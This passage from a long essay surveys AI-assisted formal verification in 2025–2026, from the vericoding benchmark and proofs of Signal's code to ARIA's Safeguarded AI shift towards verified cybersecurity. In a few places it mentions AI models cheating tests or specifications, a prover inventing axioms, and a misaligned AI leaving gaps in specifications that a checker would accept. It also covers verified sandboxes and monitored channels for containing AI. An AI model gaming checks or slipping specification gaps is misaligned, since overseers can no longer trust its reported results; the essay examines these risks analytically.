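The vericoding benchmark followed in September 2025, with 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language. They left FVAPPS out of the main results because its specifications were weaker.

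| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the right-hand column, so nobody using one model would have done as well. Combining models also inflates the paper's most quoted trend. On DafnyBench, an older test in which the model receives a finished program and supplies only the proof, the reported success rate rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. But the 96% combines several models, while the 68% came from one. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a big improvement.

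The gap between languages is partly due to automation. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to a solver, while a Lean proof has to spell out more of the argument. The models' familiarity with the language also matters. On tasks drawn from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library, at least one model solved 77.9% in Dafny but only 7.6% in Lean, where the task used a feature too new for the models to know well. These scores are therefore a weaker measure of how well the models could reason about programs than they seem. Longer solutions failed more often, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. Adding a plain English description to the formal specification made no significant difference.

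Bursuc and colleagues also read a random sample of the successes and found no further cheating. But in nearly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or poorly translated from another language (another 15%).

*VeriSoftBench*, published in February 2026, was closer to real work. Its 500 Lean proof tasks come from 23 real projects and include the surrounding files, so a proof may depend on a lemma that depends on several others. Models had only modest success and did worse as these chains of dependencies got longer. Giving them only the relevant material helped, but they still failed often.

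All these scores are now out of date. About 45% of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Work on software has sped up too. According to the Lean project, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker enforces rules on how programs share access to data. The result was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the repairs and the routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

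### Proving Signal's code

The best evidence of what AI can now verify comes from software in use, especially the messaging app Signal. BAIF began with curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that does some of Signal's cryptographic arithmetic. The library splits each large number into five 64-bit pieces for speed, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented a typical theorem about the library: one function's output equals its input modulo a certain prime, and each of the five pieces stays within a set bound.

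The developers report that verifying the library in Verus took three people five months. CryptoProver then produced a new proof of it in 11.4 hours, for $467 in model fees. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because CryptoProver started with formal contracts for the library's public functions and a stock of trusted arithmetic facts. The sandbox hid the earlier proof, but the model may have seen it in training. In a cleaner test, CryptoProver verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. It used a specification that people had written from the published standard, and it verified only the portable version, not the faster ones that use special processor instructions.

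BAIF also built VeriLib, a public site with a "trust page" for each verified project. Its tools identify a program's functions, which other functions they call, and which have specifications and proofs. They also list every axiom and unfinished proof. This is useful because the word "verified" alone would have hidden the axioms CryptoProver invented. BAIF's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* also states what its Verus proof assumes. Users must trust Verus and the solver behind it, the Rust compiler, the hardware, the specifications, and the difficulty of the underlying mathematical problem. The proof does not cover attacks that time the computation or measure its power use.

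In parallel, BAIF has been verifying a chosen subset of the library's functions in Lean, using a tool called Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean, according to Beneficial AI Foundation's *Curve25519-dalek*. By May 2026, a thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), had turned this work into an AI benchmark called Dalek Bench.

*Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that BAIF and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, then announced a larger project at a workshop in Paris in April 2026. Signal Shot is a challenge to the community to verify Signal. The first stage is to prove separately that the protocols are secure in the abstract and that individual functions do what they should. The second stage is to connect the two sets of proofs. Humans write the specifications and AI agents write proofs, which humans then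 review for readability and ease of maintenance.

Google DeepMind made that connection for one-to-one messages seven months later, in a project that took four weeks. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several security properties of libsignal, Signal's core library. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. Samuel Schlesinger, one of the paper's nine authors, also appears on BAIF's list of Signal Shot collaborators.

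These proofs are about the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the Rust compiler or a translation into Lean, but they do have to trust a formal description of the processor's instructions. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read them, but people do need to read the 26,000 lines carefully. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's explanation that human experts reviewed every specification, and that agents then picked out 1% of the code for a second human review.

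*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents worked on a small test program built around libsignal, not on the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io) lists group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks among the proof's exclusions. The result is still remarkable, and it largely settles the argument about whether AI could make proofs much easier to produce. It came from one of the world's largest AI companies rather than the small network that had been promoting the idea.

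### Deciding what to prove

In a second story from Galois, the aliens demand a verified web browser. This time humanity is lost, because nobody can say exactly what a correct browser does. Galois expects that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what they should want other software to do.

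Galois' main evidence is PDF, which has proved hard to specify even though it has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it. Users blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader tries to repair malformed files in its own slightly different way. Galois could not say whether most of the documents in one large collection were good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification, which neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do. Its clients have similar trouble. They may offer two slides or 7,000 pages of prose as a specification, and when asked whether the system should allow some odd behaviour, they often say they have never thought about it.

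The successes of 2026 fit this prediction well. Elliptic-curve arithmetic and ciphers have precise mathematical definitions, and Signal's designers had already stated their security goals. Microsoft's choices of what to verify also fit the prediction. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes AI agents that help prove that new Rust code correctly implements published standards, starting with the SHA-3 hash function and ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers.

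Galois is too pessimistic if it means that everything else must wait for a complete specification. The Rust compiler already guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language makes no memory errors, and a browser could have that guarantee without anyone specifying what a browser should do. But attackers can look for whatever a partial specification leaves out.

A good example is lean-zip, the verified version of zlib in which a programmer found two bugs. Ten AI agents built and proved it. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, this theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. More seriously, it covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker can send any file.

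The programmer, writing on kirancodes.me, removed the theorems before the tests so that the Claude agent running them wouldn't assume the code had no bugs and give up. Both bugs involved 156-byte archives that misstated their size. One listed a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking the figure against the actual file, then crashed. The other archive listed the largest size that fits in 64 bits. Lean's runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, the total wrapped round to 23, and the program prepared to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. Specifying how much memory a file can make the program request could have prevented the crash, but preventing the overflow by proof would have required verifying the runtime too.

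Cryptography has such gaps too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that hpke-rs, a library that part of Signal's code uses, failed to reject an all-zero result when two parties agree on a key. An attacker could force the shared secret to zero and predict the session's keys. A proof that the arithmetic is correct would not catch this, since zero is the correct answer for the number the attacker sends.

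Existing ways to check a specification are all incomplete. Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare each translated specification with its source, and a handful still had trivial solutions. DeepMind ran AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not meet the specifications. This is strong evidence that the specifications were not empty, but the method can only test them against mistakes already found. Writing a specification is also useful in itself, since people in the field often say that it uncovers most of a system's bugs. Galois hopes that better tools will let many more people write specifications, just as better tools have helped make programming something hundreds of millions of people can do. Atlas's specification tools were an early attempt at this, but someone still has to decide what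 the system should do in cases nobody had thought about.

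## The turn to software security, November 2025 to December 2026

Late in 2025, the largest programme allied to the community and the newsletter that covered it shifted within weeks of each other from guaranteeing how AI behaves towards securing the software that AI might attack. The programme was Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple ran with £59m from ARIA.

### The cancelled competition

Safeguarded AI originally had three parts. Mathematicians would build languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A machine-learning team would train AI to use them, and other teams would test the result on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work to a single organisation, with a grant of £18m. It wanted an applicant that would set new standards of governance and security, because the capabilities could matter globally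 and do harm if handled carelessly. In the first phase, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*.

None of them won. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalls telling ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer suggested stopping the competition right away. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

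Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same trend. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills he had meant to pay for. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal, a year later, suggest he was right.

The £18m went to the tools instead. Dalrymple wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents as well as the control of physical systems, and he hoped that AI companies would train their models on them. A model that learns to code by passing tests can learn to cheat them, but a proof checker is harder to cheat because the program has to be correct in every case, though only as the specification defines "correct". Dalrymple calls this a win-win, though it would also add to the abilities of the models whose speed had upset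 his plan.

### Why ARIA gave up on gatekeepers

Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Ammann, who had in effect been running the programme with him, took over as director. Agustín Martínez Suñe, who had defended GSAI against Dickson, is now its science and technology lead. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS built formally verified control software for vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and had expert hackers attack the software.

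In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change of course: the speed of AI progress, and the fact that timely international agreement on gatekeepers, the components that check an AI's proposals before they take effect, had become less likely.

The programme had relied on gatekeepers to get from proofs to safety. ARIA would show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only under such guarantees, which would reduce the risk from advanced AI generally. Faster AI progress helps with the demonstration because it makes proofs easier to produce, but it doesn't help secure agreement to deploy AI only in this way. If nine out of ten developers put their models behind gatekeepers, the tenth developer's model is as dangerous as before.

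The same problem ended the second phase of the physical applications. Nine teams had begun the first phase in spring 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. For example, an AI might be available only for planning drug deliveries, with a guarantee attached to each plan. This approach made most sense if companies might keep the riskiest models off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. Once anyone can use such a model for anything, making it safer for drug deliveries removes little of the danger.

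ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. One project, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. There will now be less research of this kind, which would have tested the critics' doubts about world models outside software.

Ammann replaces the gatekeeper agreement with resilience, which means making society's important systems harder to break. For example, a verified firewall protects a water company whatever AI an attacker uses, even if that AI's developer hasn't signed an agreement. This is an advantage over a scheme that needs everyone to take part, but the firewall protects only the water company, and only from attacks that have to pass through it.

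### The revised programme

The tools remain ambitious. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for combining models of very different things, such as a computer program, the weather and a neural network. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which most databases still use. The tools would also include a new kind of database for proofs, which many AI agents would work on in parallel. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so that any agent could build on what another had stored.

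For physical systems the thesis puts much of its hope in certificates that an AI finds and a simple program checks. The classic example is a Lyapunov function. It assigns a number to every state of a system, rather like the energy of a pendulum, such that the number never rises as the system runs:

> *V*(next state) ≤ *V*(current state), for every state.

Suppose a function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number never increases as the system runs. If every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system can never reach a dangerous state, and nobody has to predict what it will do. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for an electrical grid controlled by a neural network, but researchers can train a second network to represent one, then check that it meets these conditions.

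Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, people will have to rely mainly on trust in the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore helps people write and question them, for instance by showing them surprising cases that a draft would allow. Another part addresses who should decide what risk is acceptable, and how a regulator can tell that a proof applies to the system being assessed, which was Dickson's question about the company with the chatbot.

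One open question in the thesis is whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". This matters even in a programme built on not having to trust AI, because a checker removes the need for trust only from the proofs. If AI also helps to write the models and specifications, a misaligned AI could leave a gap in them, and the checker would still accept the proofs based on them.

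### The £20m cybersecurity call

ARIA published its new call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May. It opens with examples of how AI can already help attackers. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Most people conclude from such results that attackers have the advantage, since a defender must close every hole and an attacker needs only one. ARIA thinks this results from how people currently build software. An attack that only sends data to a program works by making the program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the program may do, and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behavior to exploit. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026),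 a public letter encouraging people to apply, adds that defenders who find a bug still have to install each patch on old systems that they can't easily switch off, and attackers can use the delay.

The argument is sound for the attacks it covers, but it leaves out those that trick employees, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers, or use physical side channels such as power consumption. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that proofs could stop. By that estimate, a complete solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, but most of the losses would continue even if every proof succeeded. Dickson's Mars lander had a similar problem, since its software was perfect but most of the risk lay elsewhere.

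The main obstacle has been the labor that verification requires. The seL4 kernel has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly a line and a half per working day. The call cites the vericoding benchmark from Tegmark's group and a toolchain that Atlas Computing proposed in 2025 as evidence that AI will change this, so the small network helped justify the funding. Ammann's letter also mentions the verified version of zlib, although a programmer had already found the two bugs in it.

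The call offered these terms:

| | Blue teams | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Build important software components and prove key security properties | Attack every blue team's work |
| Number planned | 3–6 | 1 |
| Money | About £2.5–3.5m each | About £2–3m |
| First deadline | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Planned period of work | September 2026 to November 2027 | September 2026 to November 2027 |

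Work proceeds in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and proving, then the red team attacks for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target with ARIA. The schedule allows at most eight cycles. ARIA chose short cycles because it doesn't know how quickly AI will improve, and a target that is ambitious in September may be easy by spring. ARIA expects teams of two to four people, who may spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

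The red team is there because a proof can't show that its own specification is incomplete. Red team members can watch the blue teams' work throughout, so they don't have to spend their week learning how the system works. Each blue team must state its threat model, meaning what it assumes an attacker can do, and ARIA says it will reject vague or inflated claims. Hatfield-Dodds had wanted people to do more threat modelling and less proving, and the call requires both.

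One of its example targets involves WireGuard, a protocol that many companies use to connect their devices over encrypted links. A separate program, the control plane, decides which devices may connect to which. The property to prove is roughly that a device can find and reach only what company policy allows. A team would show that this property holds at the start and is preserved by every operation that could change it, such as adding a device, replacing a key or withdrawing access. It would then hold after any sequence of operations. A thief with a stolen laptop could not keep using old settings once the company had withdrawn the laptop's access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company identifies people correctly. If the company issued credentials to an impostor, the impostor would get in even though the proof was still valid.

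The call's other suggestions include SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, and the systems that run AI models, where a break-in could expose users' data or let someone steal the model. The call also suggests verifying proof checkers. AI agents search for proofs so persistently that they are likely to find any bug that makes a checker accept an invalid proof.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Even at the lowest advertised figures, eight projects would use up nearly all of the budget of £20m or more. But in November ARIA was still inviting blue teams to apply, with reviews every quarter, so either the grants are smaller than planned or the budget has grown. In the call, ARIA expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, so it may also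 be stretched. If so, a week in which it finds nothing would be weaker evidence that a system is secure.

### The newsletter and the wider community

Dougherty's newsletter, *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* at the end of 2025. Dougherty still liked the 2024 position paper but had come to think of its programme as science fiction, and saw more value in fairly easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. The word "guarantee" was also a problem, because it leads readers to expect a single layer of protection with no holes, rather than the several imperfect layers of the Swiss cheese model.

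The new title also better described Dougherty's own interest in confinement, or keeping an AI in a box. For example, a team might prove that a program running inside a sandbox can open network connections only through one monitored channel. The AI inside can be an enormous neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is only about the sandbox. This avoids the hardest specification problem, since "no other connections" is much easier to write as a formula than "no harm". One project that impressed Dougherty, muInference, runs a small AI model on top of seL4.

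By spring 2026 so many people were writing about secure program synthesis, the use of AI to produce software with machine-checked security properties, that Dougherty stopped trying to cover it all. The newsletter would focus on whether any of this work reached AI security, and Dougherty's working assumption was that it would not unless somebody made it happen. The worry is reasonable, because investors can profit from verified software for banks or cryptocurrency without anyone securing an AI laboratory.

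The same edition called for an effort like the one against the millennium bug, on which companies and governments spent an estimated $300–600 billion. Ammann's letter makes the same comparison. Dougherty doubted that people agreed enough on the danger to do it again, since the millennium bug, unlike this danger, had a date. For now, the edition suggested that readers set one AI agent to find holes in widely used software and another to patch them, which involves no proofs. The newsletter also reported that the company AISLE had found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods. Proof competes for people and money with such methods, which already work on code that has no formal specification.

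Atlas Computing changed course as well, and now looks for people and organisations to take charge of neglected AI risks. It stayed involved in proof through CSLib, a shared Lean library of computer science led by Clark Barrett, Swarat Chaudhuri and others. CSLib is modelled on mathlib, which lets mathematicians working in Lean use thousands of existing results. A similar stock of definitions and theorems about algorithms would save people and AI agents from starting each proof about a program from nothing. Dougherty likes CSLib but isn't sure how much it will help, because most working programmers spend their time connecting services and seldom work with textbook algorithms.

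A secure program synthesis hackathon took place in late May 2026, and a fellowship with 14 mentors took applications until the end of that month. Both had the same three tracks: finding out what people want from a program and checking that a specification captures it, developing software from specifications, and attacking proof tools. No track was about finding proofs faster, which had been the obvious bottleneck two years earlier. Start-ups were also appearing, including Midspiral, which applies formal methods to web development.

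### Retreat or focus

One can read all this as a retreat. The 2024 framework was to provide quantitative guarantees about an AI's effects on the world, but the first results will be guarantees about firewalls and phone software. ARIA has abandoned the agreement that was supposed to turn its proofs into safety from advanced AI. The May thesis places the programme in an area of ARIA's work called "Mathematics for Safe AI", but by October the area was "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The community has moved to roughly the work that Hatfield-Dodds was willing to endorse in 2025, though he did not endorse it as an AI safety agenda.

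The opposite reading is that the community moved to software because it had learned that proofs work there. Software was always the easiest case, and it became urgent when AI began finding decades-old bugs. The longer-term work has also continued. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed as active a University of Oxford team working on the formal certification of AI agents in the world, along with several groups working on the mathematics of uncertain systems. In the thesis, Ammann describes cybersecurity as only the initial focus and names energy, transport and medical devices among the areas to try as the tools improve.

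The retreat is clearest in the theory of how proofs make AI safe. ARIA says it no longer expects the world to agree on gatekeepers in time, and resilience replaces only part of what gatekeepers were meant to do. An AI agent in a perfectly verified sandbox can still deceive a company's customers if it has permission to email them. The change in technical work seems more like focus than retreat, because verified sandboxes and secure model weights would be useful under almost any plan for controlling AI, including the original one.

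Whether the programme returns to physical systems depends partly on how much time is left. Safeguarded AI ends in December 2027, a month after the blue teams finish. As of May, Ammann had not decided whether to open another call for applications before then.
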